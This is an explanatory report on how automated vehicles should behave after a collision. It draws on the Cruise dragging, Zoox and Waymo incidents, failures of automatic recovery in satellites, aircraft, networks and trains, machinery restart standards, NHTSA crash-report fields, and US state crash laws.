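A common way to measure coverage starts by describing each scenario with a list of parameters. *Formal Certification Methods for Automated Vehicle Safety Assessment* (2022) treats the ranges of those parameters as the sides of a box. The volume of the box is the product of the continuous ranges and the number of options for each discrete parameter. Coverage is the share of that volume in which engineers have verified safety.

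Suppose a test set varies the car's speed from 0 to 15 m/s, a pedestrian's speed from 0 to 3 m/s, and the lighting among four settings. The total volume is 15 × 3 × 4 = 180. If engineers have verified every case up to a car speed of 12 m/s, they have covered 144, or 80%. Adding the pedestrian's position after contact, which can be clear of the car, beside it or underneath, triples the total to 540. If the verified cases all have the pedestrian clear of the car, coverage falls to 27%, although neither the car nor the tests have changed.

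How much a high coverage percentage shows therefore depends on what the parameters leave out. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021) distinguishes covering a given set of scenarios from finding all of a system's weaknesses and the conditions that trigger them, and treats the second as essential for safety analysis. However, a team can find every dangerous case in its chosen set and still miss one that the set does not represent.

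*Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database for the Scenario-Based Assessment* (2024) applied several coverage measures to more than 200,000 highway scenarios in 10 categories. It found that 100% coverage was possible under certain conditions, and that the measures could show what to add when coverage fell short. But it left the question of how complete the data was to future research. The method in *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2023) can identify combinations of features missing from recorded drives, but someone has to specify the features first.

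*Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) concludes that no dataset can cover every possible scenario, because scenarios can vary without limit. It also notes that labels written by experts cannot reveal a type of scenario that the labels do not describe. One method it reviews treats data collection like drawing colored balls from an urn until every color has appeared. If 100 categories each account for 1 in 10,000 collisions, a company would need roughly 76,000 collisions to be 95% sure of seeing all of them. Even this calculation requires assuming how many categories there are and how rare they are.

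*SCOUT* (2025), a proposal for cheaper coverage checks, likewise accepts that exposing a system to every unsafe event is impractical.

### Tests that continue past the impact

Engineers can test what a car does after a crash without a complete list of crashes. They can start with the car stopped and a person touching it, then make different parts of the system fail. The table gives a possible set of tests.

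| What the testers change | Examples |
|---|---|
| Position of the dummy | In front of the bumper, beside a front corner, under the car, with a leg against a wheel |
| Impact location | Replace "front" with "left", "right" or "rear" |
| Tracking | Delete the pedestrian at the moment of contact |
| Map | Mislabel the edge of the lane |
| Sensors | Block a lidar, blind a camera or knock one out of alignment |
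| Remote connection | Cut it, or delay the video by 30 seconds |

The car passes if it does not try to move under its own power before someone confirms that the space is clear. Testers also need cases with an empty box or a harmless jolt, because otherwise a car that never moved again would pass every test. Engineers can run the test without driving over the dummy by disconnecting the motor and checking whether the software sends a command to accelerate.

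Fault injection means deliberately supplying a wrong value. It is especially useful here because nobody has to imagine how the error could arise. A tester could have replaced "front" with "left" in Cruise's software without having to think of a Nissan, a fall from its roof or a leg bent toward the next lane.

A test with one injected error might still have missed the problem. On October 2, the car was already in the lane nearest the curb, and with a correct map it would probably have stayed there. A test in the same place that changed only the impact location could therefore have passed. Engineers would have had to add the map error too, or run the test one lane farther from the curb.

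This is a good reason to test combinations. Six dummy positions, four impact locations, two tracking states, two map states, three sensor states and three connection states give 864 combinations, which is manageable in simulation. If that is too many, about two dozen well-chosen runs can include every pair of settings, such as a side impact with a wrong lane edge.

Simulation works for most of the software errors, but physical tests are better for checking what the sensors detect. Engineers can place a dummy under a real car to check whether an arm near the wheel appears in any camera image and whether resistance from a body shows up in the wheel-speed data. They can then use those measurements to make the simulations more realistic.

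Cruise ran simulations of this general kind, but apparently only after the crash. Its statement that a car with the updated software would have stayed stationary on October 2 covers only that crash. The recall report does not describe how the update performed with other body positions, a damaged sensor or a lost connection.

### A longer list or a general rule?

Scenario testing can support a strong claim about a well-defined set of situations. If engineers specify the range of speeds, positions and lighting, they can calculate how much of that range they have tested and look for gaps. Adding cases also finds faults, and a company that tested thousands of post-collision situations would be much safer than one that tested none. But the share tested can't show that the engineers included every relevant parameter, so they need other evidence to claim that the set is complete.

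The alternative is a safety rule that applies in every scenario, such as requiring the car to stay still after possible contact with a person until someone confirms that the way is clear. The rule doesn't require the team to foresee how the person got there.

*PC-Diffuser* is a related example from collision avoidance. It adds a safety filter to a learned planner and tests it on 68 nuPlan scenarios in which the original planner always collides, about 7% of a standard test set. The filter uses a control barrier function, which is a measure, h, that stays at or above zero while the car is safe. In general, such a filter allows only commands that satisfy

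rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive constant. If h is the distance to a pedestrian minus a safety margin, the car can approach quickly only while the distance is large.

A rule like this can be wrong after a collision, even if it works well before one. Once the car is touching the pedestrian, h is negative, so the right-hand side becomes positive and the formula requires the distance to grow. A filter based only on distance would make the car move away, which is dangerous if she is underneath. The rule may therefore need replacing at the moment of contact.

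A rule against moving also depends on the car detecting the contact. The rule needs exceptions, such as for a car stopped on a railroad crossing, so designers would still have to list some situations.

Even so, the rule leaves much less to test. Engineers mainly have to show that the car detects contact, that nothing can override the hold by mistake, and that the exceptions apply only when they should. Without the rule, they have to show that the car chooses correctly for every combination of injured person, impact location, map and traffic. The rule is therefore the better basis for post-collision behavior, and scenario tests are the best way to find out whether it works.

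The rule of three can then help set the number of tests. To show with 95% confidence that a car misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 contacts, a company would need about 3,000 staged contacts without a miss. Those contacts would have to represent real ones, including slow impacts and people already on the ground. The company would also have to repeat enough of them after any update that could affect detection.

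## When have automatic recovery actions caused further harm in other fields?

The pattern behind the Cruise dragging is older than robotaxis. In several other fields, an automatic system has detected trouble, misjudged its own state or surroundings, and added harm while trying to restore safety or service. The cases here involve a satellite, an airliner, two networks and a railway. They give evidence of how automatic recovery goes wrong, but they can't show how often it does, because investigators rarely write reports about the times it worked.

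### The loss of the Hitomi satellite

In March 2016, less than six weeks after launch, the Japanese X-ray observatory Hitomi broke up in orbit after two automatic corrections. The *Hitomi Experience Report* (2016) by JAXA, Japan's space agency, relies partly on simulation because the agency had no contact with the satellite in its last half hour.

Hitomi measured its rotation with gyroscopes, and a star tracker, a camera that works out orientation from the stars, corrected their drift. On March 26, just after the satellite had turned toward a new target, the star tracker stopped giving readings partway through a correction. This left the software with a drift estimate of 21.7 degrees per hour, which was far too high, so it calculated that the satellite was rotating when it was not. The software tried to stop the rotation with a reaction wheel, a flywheel that turns the satellite when the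 wheel's speed changes, and this made the satellite start rotating.

The star tracker was working again about four minutes later. At 21.7 degrees per hour, an error of one degree builds up in less than three minutes, so by then the tracker's readings differed from the software's estimate by more than one degree. To filter out bad readings, the software rejected any that were that far off, and it therefore kept the wrong estimate.

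Hitomi also had a sun sensor, which could have shown that the solar panels were turning away from the sun. Its useful field of view was narrower than the satellite's normal pointing range, so the engineers left it out of fault detection to avoid false alarms that would interrupt observations. They considered an automatic alarm for missing star-tracker updates but left monitoring them to ground staff.

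Over the next six hours, momentum built up in the wheels until they reached their limit. The software then switched to "safe hold", which uses thrusters to stop any rotation and point the panels at the sun. This was a sensible response, but the thruster settings were wrong. Four weeks earlier, an operator doing the task for the first time had entered negative numbers that should have been positive, and nobody had checked the result in the simulator. The thrusters sped up the rotation until the solar panels broke off.

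The second correction did most of the damage. The first had left the satellite turning at about 22 degrees per hour. JAXA estimates that the satellite's weakest parts would break at 90 degrees per second, more than 14,000 times as fast. A recovery mode seldom runs, so a mistake in it can go unnoticed until the satellite depends on that mode.

### Repeated nose-down commands on the Boeing 737 MAX

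The 737 MAX had a stability aid called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). It lowered the nose when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too high. Indonesia's final accident report, quoted in Cranfield University's *Lion Air Flight 610*, lists MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor.

On October 29, 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one, according to the NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, part of the tail, to push the nose down for 10 seconds. The pilots corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS did it again. Later in the flight, it pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019, an Ethiopian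 Airlines flight crashed after a similar failure in which the two sensors were 59 degrees apart, killing 157 people.

The pilots' corrections did not last because MCAS reset whenever they released the trim switch, which adjusts the stabilizer, and could act again five seconds later (FAA, 2020). Each MCAS command also moved the stabilizer by a fixed amount, regardless of its position, so movements that the pilots didn't fully reverse added up.

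Pilots could stop this by switching off the electric trim. A different crew did so on the same Lion Air plane's previous flight, after the same false reading, and flew on by hand. But the design depended on pilots recognizing the problem quickly. Boeing followed guidance that they would respond within three seconds, and the crew on the fatal flight took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*.

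Boeing had tested unintended MCAS commands in a simulator by moving the stabilizer directly, without simulating the false sensor reading that could cause the movement. The NTSB points out that the test pilots therefore did not face the reading's other effects, including airspeed and altitude alerts and a shaking control column.

Similarly, a robotaxi test that changes only the impact label from "front" to "left" would miss any other effects of the underlying fault.

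### Failovers and retries in computer networks

In October 2025, a fault at Amazon's cloud business, AWS, disrupted many online services for more than 14 hours. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, two automatic recovery processes made the disruption worse.

The first was a retry loop that began after engineers had fixed the original fault at 2:25 a.m. A management system tried to re-establish its links with so many servers that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and the system queued more attempts. It stopped making progress until engineers limited the incoming work and restarted some of its machines. All the links were back by 5:28 a.m.

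The second involved load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines. An automatic health check removes machines that fail its tests. That morning it was testing new machines before their network settings had arrived, so working equipment sometimes failed. The system removed and restored machines as the results changed, which overloaded the health check and triggered a larger automatic failover that removed still more capacity. Some customers' applications no longer had enough machines to handle their traffic.

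Monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched off the automatic failover, the healthy machines returned to service, and the extra connection errors ended. AWS has since planned to limit how much capacity one load balancer can remove this way, which will reduce the harm from a wrong diagnosis without making the diagnosis more accurate.

An AT&T outage in February 2024 shows that even a protective shutdown can do great harm. The FCC, the US telecommunications regulator, describes the failure in its *February 22, 2024 AT&T Mobility Network Outage Report and Findings*. Three minutes after AT&T added a misconfigured piece of equipment, the network entered "protect mode" to shield other services and disconnected every device. The outage affected more than 125 million devices and blocked more than 25,000 calls to 911, according to Urgent Communications' *FCC report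 outlines cause of AT&T's February outage, impact on FirstNet*.

Android Authority reports that AT&T reversed the change within two hours, but full recovery took more than 12 because so many devices tried to register again. The network may have correctly detected a fault, but it was a mistake to cut off everyone and then restart in a way the registration system could not handle.

### Trains that leave with someone caught in the doors

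Train door accidents are the closest physical match to the Cruise crash, although a driver usually starts the train. *Passenger trapped and dragged at Ealing Broadway* (2026), by Britain's rail accident investigators, RAIB, describes one at a London station on November 24, 2024. A passenger's companion pulled the closing doors open and boarded. The doors reopened, then automatically tried to close again and trapped the passenger's hand, and the train dragged the passenger.

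An interlock prevents the train from drawing power until its doors have closed and locked. Two seconds after the doors trapped the passenger's hand, the interlock indicated that they were closed and locked. The driver checked the monitors, applied power three seconds later, and did not notice the passenger. The train dragged the passenger, who stayed upright, for about 12 meters (39 feet) at up to 4.7 mph. Another passenger and a member of staff pulled the hand free. The injury was probably minor.

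The doors met the standard, which requires them to detect a bar 30 mm thick and 60 mm high. An average small adult's finger is about 18 mm thick. The standard also specifies that the doors should not detect a bar measuring 10 by 50 mm, and that the train should still be able to leave. The interlock therefore reliably indicated that the doors had locked, but someone could still be caught in them.

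In 2015 a train left with a woman's backpack strap caught in its doors, and she fell between the train and the platform, suffering life-changing injuries, according to RAIB's *Report 03/2016 West Wickham* (2016). In 2018 a train at Notting Hill Gate dragged a passenger into a tunnel by a trapped bag, as RAIB's *Summary of Learning 03* (2024) recounts. RAIB's *Passenger accident at Hayes & Harlington station* (2016) had already warned that interlocks may not detect hands, straps or clothing.

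In its report on another accident, at Ealing Broadway, RAIB explains that the driver's final look along the train is meant to catch thin objects that the doors fail to detect. A crowded platform made that check harder. Some London Underground trains have door edges that can detect thin objects and stop the train from starting. The designers of the Ealing Broadway train considered a similar feature but left it out because they thought the technology was immature and might make the trains less reliable.

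### How factories restart a stopped machine

An unexpected restart can crush or cut a worker who has reached into a stopped machine to clear a jam. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2017), known as ISO 14118, is about preventing such restarts while people are in danger zones. It covers stored energy, such as a compressed spring, as well as electrical power.

The more specific restart rule is in ISO 13849-1, which covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. *5.2.2 Manual reset function*, a forum post, quotes the clause. When the risk assessment requires a manual reset, a person must confirm the end of a protective stop with a separate, deliberate action. The reset must "not initiate motion or a hazardous situation by itself". It only allows the controls to accept "a separate start command".

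Restarting the machine takes two steps, and pressing the reset button cannot set it moving. The reset works only when the safeguards are working. It takes effect when the person releases the button, so a taped-down button should not keep resetting the machine.

The rule concerns what a person can see from the place where they reset the machine, although people often summarize it as requiring whoever restarts the machine to see the danger zone. The documentation for PLCnext, an industrial control platform, paraphrases the clause as requiring "an unlimited view of the zone of operation" from the reset control.

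If part of the zone is out of sight, the standard recommends using two reset devices, the first inside the zone, according to Fortress Safety's *What is the correct way to restart machinery safely*. Someone then has to enter the zone before the machine can restart. Another standard, ISO 13850, applies a similar principle to emergency stops. The machine must stay stopped until an operator intentionally resets the switch, according to IDEC, which makes emergency-stop switches.

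The Cruise car had no equivalent step. A factory machine that restarted itself almost immediately after hitting a worker would defeat the purpose of these rules.

### When waiting for a person is worse

These rules suit factories because a stopped machine is usually safe, but an airliner cannot stop in midair, and a phone network that stays disconnected blocks emergency calls. Ground staff were in contact with Hitomi for only about 38 minutes of the six hours before safe hold began, so a satellite that always waited for instructions could run out of power before they arrived.

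After the 737 MAX crashes, the FAA required changes that made the plane less dependent on how quickly its pilots react. MCAS now uses both sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to raise the nose. Boeing also added an automatic monitor that can shut down erroneous stabilizer commands from the flight computers, so safety in that type of failure no longer depends on a pilot's reaction time.

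Obstacle detection also had some success at Ealing Broadway. Four seconds before the doors closed on the passenger's hand, they had reopened for the companion, who was forcing a way through. RAIB thinks it had probably also held other doors open for people getting off. If the driver had needed to notice each of those passengers and press a button, some would probably have been hurt.

Reopening a door is a good action to automate because a mistake wastes only a few seconds. AWS judged its failover similarly and switched it back on that afternoon, once the underlying problem had passed.

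### What separates the good actions from the bad ones?

A short formula shows how much confidence an automatic action needs. Let q be the chance that the system's diagnosis is right, B the harm that the action prevents if it is right, and H the harm that the action causes if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing, on average, only if

q × B > (1 − q) × H, or q > H / (B + H)

If a mistaken action does as much harm as a correct one prevents, the diagnosis has to be right more than half the time for the action to reduce harm on average. If a mistake does 100 times as much harm as a correct action prevents, the diagnosis has to be right more than 99% of the time. An independent check can make the diagnosis more likely to be right. A mistaken action does less harm if someone can quickly reverse it and has time to intervene.

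| Case | How sure was the diagnosis? | Could someone undo the action? | Was there an independent check? | Time to intervene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitomi | Wrong estimate, contradicted by the star tracker | Yes, until the thrusters fired | The software rejected the star tracker and did not use the sun sensor | About six hours, mostly out of contact |
| 737 MAX (Lion Air) | One false sensor reading | Yes, but MCAS repeated it | A second sensor, which MCAS did not use | Five seconds between commands |
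| AWS failover | Health checks that kept changing | Yes, fully | Engineers and separate monitoring | Hours |
| Ealing Broadway | Doors locked, but a hand undetected | The train could stop, but an injury could be permanent | The driver's monitors and platform staff | Three seconds before the train moved |
| Cruise | Wrong impact location | The car could stop, but the injury was permanent | Camera and wheel data that the software did not use to keep the car still | About 0.05 seconds before the car moved |

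In the Hitomi, 737 MAX and Cruise cases, the system already had data that conflicted with its diagnosis. Using that data to block the action would have helped more than adding sensors. When two sensors disagree, the software may not be able to determine which one is wrong, but the disagreement is a good reason not to act if doing nothing is safe for the moment.

People can use the time they have to intervene only if they understand what is happening. Hitomi's ground team had hours, and data from each of the satellite's last three contacts showed an abnormal orientation. The Lion Air pilots had minutes, during which they were dealing with several alarms at once.

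### Where the comparison with a car fails

A factory can fence off a machine, train the people who work near it and put the reset button where the person pressing it can see the danger zone. A robotaxi's danger zone moves with it through public streets, among people who may never have heard of the company. Stopping a factory machine mainly interrupts production, but a car stopped in a lane can also expose other people to a crash.

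Railways can do much more than a car can to make standing still safe. A few minutes after the Ealing Broadway accident, someone opened a door on the side of the train facing another track. Fearing that a passenger had climbed out, the driver made an emergency call to every train in the area. The signaller blocked the line, and the driver checked that nobody was on it.

A robotaxi cannot stop the traffic behind it in this way. Its remote staff could perform the deliberate reset that the machinery rule requires, but their cameras may not give them the unlimited view it also requires.

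## Have other robotaxis moved when they should have stayed still?

At least one has. In May 2025, a Zoox robotaxi started to move while a scooter rider lay on the ground beside it. It did not touch the rider again. There appears to be no confirmed dragging by a robotaxi since the Cruise crash, but federal crash reports are a poor way to find one.

### The Zoox recall

On May 8, 2025, an electric scooter hit an empty Zoox robotaxi in San Francisco, and the rider fell right next to the car. The car then began to move. The rider had minor injuries, which NHTSA's recall report attributes to the first collision.

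Zoox has given two slightly different accounts. In the recall report, the car was stopped when the scooter hit it. In an earlier company statement, which Claims Journal (2025) reported, the car was turning at low speed, continued its turn after the impact and then stopped. The difference matters because a stopped car needs a new command to move, while a car that continues a turn may have failed to detect the impact. The accounts could both be true if the car had paused partway through the turn. Neither explains how far the car moved after the impact or what made it stop.

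Recall 25E037 covered 270 vehicles, some of them test cars with drivers. A vehicle that was stopped, about to set off or moving slower than 0.5 m/s (1.1 mph) could lose track of a person lying in certain places right beside it and drive off.

Zoox paused all its driverless cars after the crash. Within a week it had found the cause, written an update and tested it in simulation and on real vehicles. By May 21 it had installed the update on every affected car in use on public roads. According to Claims Journal, the update improves the tracking of nearby pedestrians and prevents the car from moving when someone is close. The second change is more useful, but only if it still works when the tracking fails, which the recall report does not address.

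### What happened to the separate impact detector?

Zoox told NHTSA that the risk did not exist at higher speeds, for two reasons. It considered a loss of tracking "highly unlikely while the vehicle is in motion". And if a collision had put the person next to the car, "a separate, parallel system" would detect the impact and alert remote staff to investigate.

The second reason is hard to reconcile with the May 8 event, when a collision had put the rider next to the car. The event doesn't strictly contradict Zoox's claim, which was only about higher speeds. But a detector that senses impacts should work at least as well on a stationary car, where jolts from potholes can't be mistaken for a collision.

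Zoox did not report whether the detector responded that day. If it missed the impact, then it can miss low-speed impacts, and tracking was also weakest at low speed. If it did alert remote staff, the alert did not keep the car still, though a remote worker may have stopped the car after it started to move. That would strengthen the case for a detector that holds the brakes itself.

Zoox's first reason is also somewhat doubtful. The Cruise car was moving at about 18 mph when its tracking of the pedestrian became intermittent. Zoox's cars have different sensors and may track pedestrians better, but the company gave no figure for "highly unlikely".

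The low speed in the recall doesn't make the defect minor either. A car that accelerates gently, at 1 m/s², reaches 0.5 m/s after half a second, having moved about 5 inches. If the rider's arm had been against a wheel, the car could have run over it before reaching the speed at which Zoox's reassurance applies.

### A collision in Santa Monica where the car stayed put

The best-documented example of a robotaxi stopping and waiting comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) by the NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents. At about 8:30 a.m. on January 23, 2026, an empty Waymo was driving at 17 mph through a school zone in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car waiting in the opposite lane and ran across the road from between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo braked but hit her near its right headlight.

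The girl fell, then walked to the curb. The car kept braking and stopped in its lane almost at once. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911 and later directed the car to the curb farther along the street, where it stayed until the police arrived. The girl reported minor injuries and did not need an ambulance.

Platform Aeronaut's *Report 30270-13850* (2026), a copy of Waymo's crash report to NHTSA, lists a speed of 6 mph, evidently the speed at impact. Hard braking at 8 m/s² would stop a car from that speed in about a third of a second and 18 inches, so the two accounts are consistent.

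This is close to the sequence that Koopman recommends, in which the car stops and moves only after a person has looked at the scene. It was a fairly easy test, though, because the girl got up and walked away, so her position was never in doubt. The harder part was checking that nobody else was in the way, since there were other children nearby (NHTSA, 2026). NTSB's account doesn't include how long the car was stopped before it moved, or whether it would have stayed still without an instruction.

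NHTSA opened its own preliminary evaluation five days after the collision. NTSB released its preliminary account on March 3, 2026, and appears not to have published a final report or a probable cause since. The final report could show whether the car stayed still because a rule required it or because it had nowhere to go yet.

### Was the Cruise crash a freak event?

Two crashes in July 2026 weaken the view, held by some Cruise staff, that another driver's hit-and-run was too far-fetched for their software to anticipate.

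In Miami Beach, a Waymo car stopped for a car pulling out of a parking space. The other car began a U-turn and hit a cyclist, whose bicycle flew into the front of the stationary Waymo. The cyclist went to the hospital with serious injuries. The Machine Record, a public register of robot incidents, reproduces Waymo's account and cites NHTSA report 30270-15830 as its source, although the page's source link has a different report number.

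On July 26, a driver in Los Angeles hit a pedestrian, crossed the double yellow lines and struck the front left of a Waymo car with passengers inside. The pedestrian was seriously injured. The Machine Record's *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* attributes these details to Waymo's report to NHTSA, number 30270-16028.

In both cases another driver hit someone, and part of that crash then reached a robotaxi. If such crashes happen at random, two in a month is consistent with a long-run average of between one every four months and seven a month. That range is probably too high, because it comes from a month that stands out for having two. Even so, the two crashes show that a robotaxi company should expect other drivers to knock people down near its cars.

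The rest of the Cruise sequence still looks rare. Neither Waymo ran over the injured person, and there is no sign that either car misjudged its collision. In Miami Beach, only the bicycle reached the car, which had already stopped.

The Los Angeles crash also shows a gap in a rule that keeps a robotaxi still only after contact with a person. The Waymo collided with a car, so software following that rule might have pulled over while an injured pedestrian lay nearby.

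### Someone trapped under a robotaxi in China

People have ended up under robotaxis in other ways too. On December 6, 2025, bystanders and police in Zhuzhou, China, lifted a robotaxi to free a person trapped beneath it. The car belonged to Hello, a bike-sharing company that had begun testing there four months earlier. Caixin's *Robotaxi Crash in Hunan Stokes Fears of Regulatory Backlash* (2025) confirms the rescue from video footage and cites media reports that two people went to the hospital.

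Neither Caixin nor Zhou and Lin, in *Hello robotaxi crash tests China's autonomous-driving rollout as liability questions linger*, explain how the person ended up under the car or whether the car moved after first contact. The crash therefore supports treating a trapped person as a foreseeable outcome, but it is not evidence of a second dragging. Police commissioned technical tests of the vehicle, according to the AI Incident Database's *Baidu Apollo RT6*, and those tests might answer both questions.

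Zhou and Lin also describe an earlier incident that bears more directly on movement after a crash. A passenger reported that on November 28 her Hello robotaxi hit another vehicle and then drove about 200 meters to her destination. She didn't notice anyone taking over, but customer service later told her that a safety operator had intervened. This is one passenger's account, and it doesn't show whether the software missed the collision or a person decided to keep going.

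A robotaxi can also start moving toward a person without an earlier collision. In July 2024, a car operated by the Chinese technology company Baidu started moving at a green light in Wuhan and touched a pedestrian who was reportedly crossing against the signal. Baidu said the contact was minor, according to Euronews' *Chinese driverless car hits a person crossing against the light* (2024). Checking that the space around the car is clear would be useful every time it sets off, not just after a crash.

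### How stuck cars free themselves

On November 17, 2026, a driverless Waymo became stranded on trolley tracks in downtown San Diego. It reversed through a gate arm to get clear while the warning lights were flashing and the gates were down. This damaged the barrier, but there were no reports of a train hitting the car, according to The Machine Record's *A driverless Waymo robotaxi stopped on San Diego trolley tracks*. The press reports behind that entry do not establish whether the software or a remote worker chose to reverse. *Push for local control of driverless vehicles continues* (Murga, 2026) reported that local transportation officials have since called for more local control over driverless cars.

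The main mistake was stopping on the tracks. Once the car was there, moving was probably the right decision, because a broken gate arm is trivial compared with a collision with a trolley. But reversing through a lowered gate takes a car toward where people wait for the trolley to pass, so the car needed to check the space behind it first.

The incident also shows how a rule that stops a car after contact could be dangerous. A car that held its brakes as soon as it touched the gate arm could have stayed on the tracks in front of a train. Designers of an independent device that can block the motor need to provide for this exception too. The device must either tell a gate arm from a person or let someone release it within seconds.

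In August 2026, Carscoops' *A Tesla Robotaxi Got Boxed In By Bollards* described a video posted by a frequent user of Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin. The car turned into a corner that bollards had closed off to protect pedestrians, sat there for several seconds, then pushed out between two of the bollards and hit them. No train was coming toward this car, so it could have waited for help. As in San Diego, it is unclear whether a remote worker was involved.

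Nobody was hurt in either incident, but both cars drove into a solid object to get out of a difficult situation, which is dangerous if the software has misidentified the object.

### Do crash reports record what the car did next?

NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated vehicles and publishes the results. The June 2025 edition of its *Standing General Order 2021-01 Incident Report* lists the data fields. Companies choose the car's movement before the crash from a list that includes "Proceeding Straight" and "Backing", and enter its speed and the parts that made contact. There seems to be no equivalent field for movement after the impact.

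For the Cruise crash, those fields would show that a car traveling straight ahead at about 19 mph hit a pedestrian, but not that the car then stopped and drove another 20 feet.

The closest substitute is a field for contact with the underside of the car. A researcher who searched for pedestrian collisions with that box checked might find cases where someone was run over, but couldn't tell from that field whether the car moved again afterward.

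That leaves the narrative, a free-text field of up to 4,000 characters in which companies are supposed to include post-crash details. The details they include vary a great deal, as three of Waymo's 2026 narratives show. The Los Angeles crash in the table is a different one, from September, described in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*.

| Crash | What Waymo wrote about events after first contact | What Waymo left out |
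|---|---|---|
| Santa Monica, January | The pedestrian reported minor injuries | The stop in the lane, the 911 call and the move to the curb |
| Miami Beach, July | The cyclist went to the hospital | Whether the car stayed where it was |
| Los Angeles, September | An SUV's impact pushed the car backward into a streetlight | Whether the car then tried to drive |

Waymo had no obvious reason to hide its conduct in Santa Monica, since the car and the remote worker seem to have acted well. The omission suggests that companies leave out post-crash movement mainly because they aren't specifically asked about it.

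Companies may also ask to keep parts of the narrative confidential. Consumer Reports objects in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that this could conceal critical details. Confidentiality is a particular problem here because the narrative is the only place where movement after an impact is likely to appear.

Research based on these reports has the same gap. *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type* (Wiacek, 2026) presents the NHTSA review of 1,493 crashes that Espeland drew on. As the title indicates, it sorts crashes by what the vehicle was doing beforehand.

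### What the data can show about frequency

The federal reports can show that a type of crash happens, but not how often robotaxis move when they should stay still. NHTSA warns that the reports may be unverified or incomplete, that one crash can have several reports, and that the totals are not adjusted for factors such as the distance each fleet drives.

Crash reports to NHTSA leave out near misses because the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) counts an event as a crash only if a physical impact causes, or allegedly causes, injury or damage. Zoox had to report the May 8 event because the scooter hit the car. If the rider had fallen beside the car and the car had driven off without touching anyone, the same software defect would not have produced a reportable crash.

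Even reading every narrative would give only a loose upper limit on how often robotaxis move when they should stay still. Suppose a researcher reads 100 accounts of collisions with pedestrians, and only 30 describe what the car did next. If the car stayed still in all 30, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 10%. Counting the other 70 cars as having stayed still would lower that limit to 3%, but there would be no evidence that they did.

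NHTSA could fix much of this by asking whether the car moved under its own power after first contact, how far it went, and who or what had confirmed that the way was clear. Companies already have the answers in their vehicle logs. But NHTSA has been shortening the form, and in a May 2026 notice it described removing data elements that are "not safety critical".

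## What does the law require after a crash when no one is driving?

Traffic law gives most duties after a crash to the driver, whom lawmakers assumed would be a person sitting in the car. Several US states have since settled who is responsible when no one is driving, but they have paid much less attention to whether the car may move again. None of the laws compared here expressly requires anyone to check for a person under the car before it moves.

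### What a human driver has to do

California's law is typical. Under section 20001 of the California Vehicle Code, a driver in an accident that injures someone else "shall immediately stop the vehicle at the scene of the accident". A driver who doesn't stop can go to prison, for up to four years if the victim dies or suffers a permanent, serious injury.

Section 20003 of the California Vehicle Code also requires the driver to identify themselves and the car to the person struck and to any police officer at the scene. The driver must give injured people reasonable assistance, which includes arranging transport to a doctor or hospital if they clearly need treatment or ask to go. If someone dies and no officer is at the scene, section 20004 requires the driver to report the accident to the police.

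A California appeals court said in 1991 that these rules are meant to stop drivers from leaving injured people without medical care, or from avoiding liability by hiding who they are. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes the decision.

| Duty in California | Who or what could perform it for an empty car |
|---|---|
| Stop at once | The ADS, because remote staff would be too late |
| Stay at the scene | The ADS, or remote staff who can immobilize the car |
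| Give names, addresses and the registration number | A screen, documents in the car or remote staff |
| Show a driver's license on request | Nobody in the car, though the law requires this only if a license is available |
| Help the injured | Remote staff can call an ambulance, but first aid needs someone at the scene |
| Report a death to the police | The company |

Most of these duties are fairly easy to reassign. A remote worker can call 911, as one did after the Santa Monica collision. It is harder to say whom a prosecutor could charge if nobody performs the duties.

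Sections 20001 and 20003 apply to "the driver". The California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* defines a driver as a natural person who controls the car when it is not in autonomous mode. The state's rules on commercial robotaxis use the same definitions. By that definition, a robotaxi driving itself has no driver. The definition applies only to the DMV's rules, so a court could read "driver" in the Vehicle Code differently. A separate state law, section 38750, defines the operator of a car with an empty driver's seat as whoever causes the autonomous technology to engage. That is presumably the company, since the DMV's definition of a passenger excludes anyone who engages the technology.

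Even if the company counts as the driver, a criminal case would be difficult. California courts require proof that the driver knew someone was hurt, or knew the crash was serious enough to make an injury likely. On October 2, Cruise's software registered a collision and put the object it had hit in the same group as pedestrians. It is unclear whether a court would treat that as the company's knowledge.

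### How other states fill the gap

Texas traffic law used to treat the owner of an automated driving system (ADS) as the vehicle's operator. The Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 2807* changed this. When an ADS is engaged, the law now reads, "the automated driving system is the operator of the vehicle". The police issue any citation to the vehicle's owner or to the company that holds the state's authorization. The change took effect on September 1, 2025, according to the Texas Transportation Code's *Vehicle Operators*.

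After a collision in Texas, the vehicle or a person acting on its behalf "shall comply with Chapter 550", the state's ordinary crash law. After an injury crash, that chapter requires the operator to determine immediately whether a person is involved and whether that person needs aid. Applied literally to an ADS, this comes close to the rule Koopman recommends, although it does not forbid the car from moving in the meantime. The Cruise car had lost track of the pedestrian and made no attempt to find her, so it would have had trouble meeting this requirement.

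Iowa and South Dakota hold the owner responsible. The Iowa Code's *Accidents* (2019) requires a driverless vehicle to stay at the scene and follow the ordinary crash rules "to the extent possible". If it fails, the law attributes the failure to the owner, who "may be charged and convicted". South Dakota Codified Laws' *Accident involving fully autonomous vehicles* (2024) has a similar provision. In both states, a company could therefore be guilty of leaving the scene even if no employee decided to leave.

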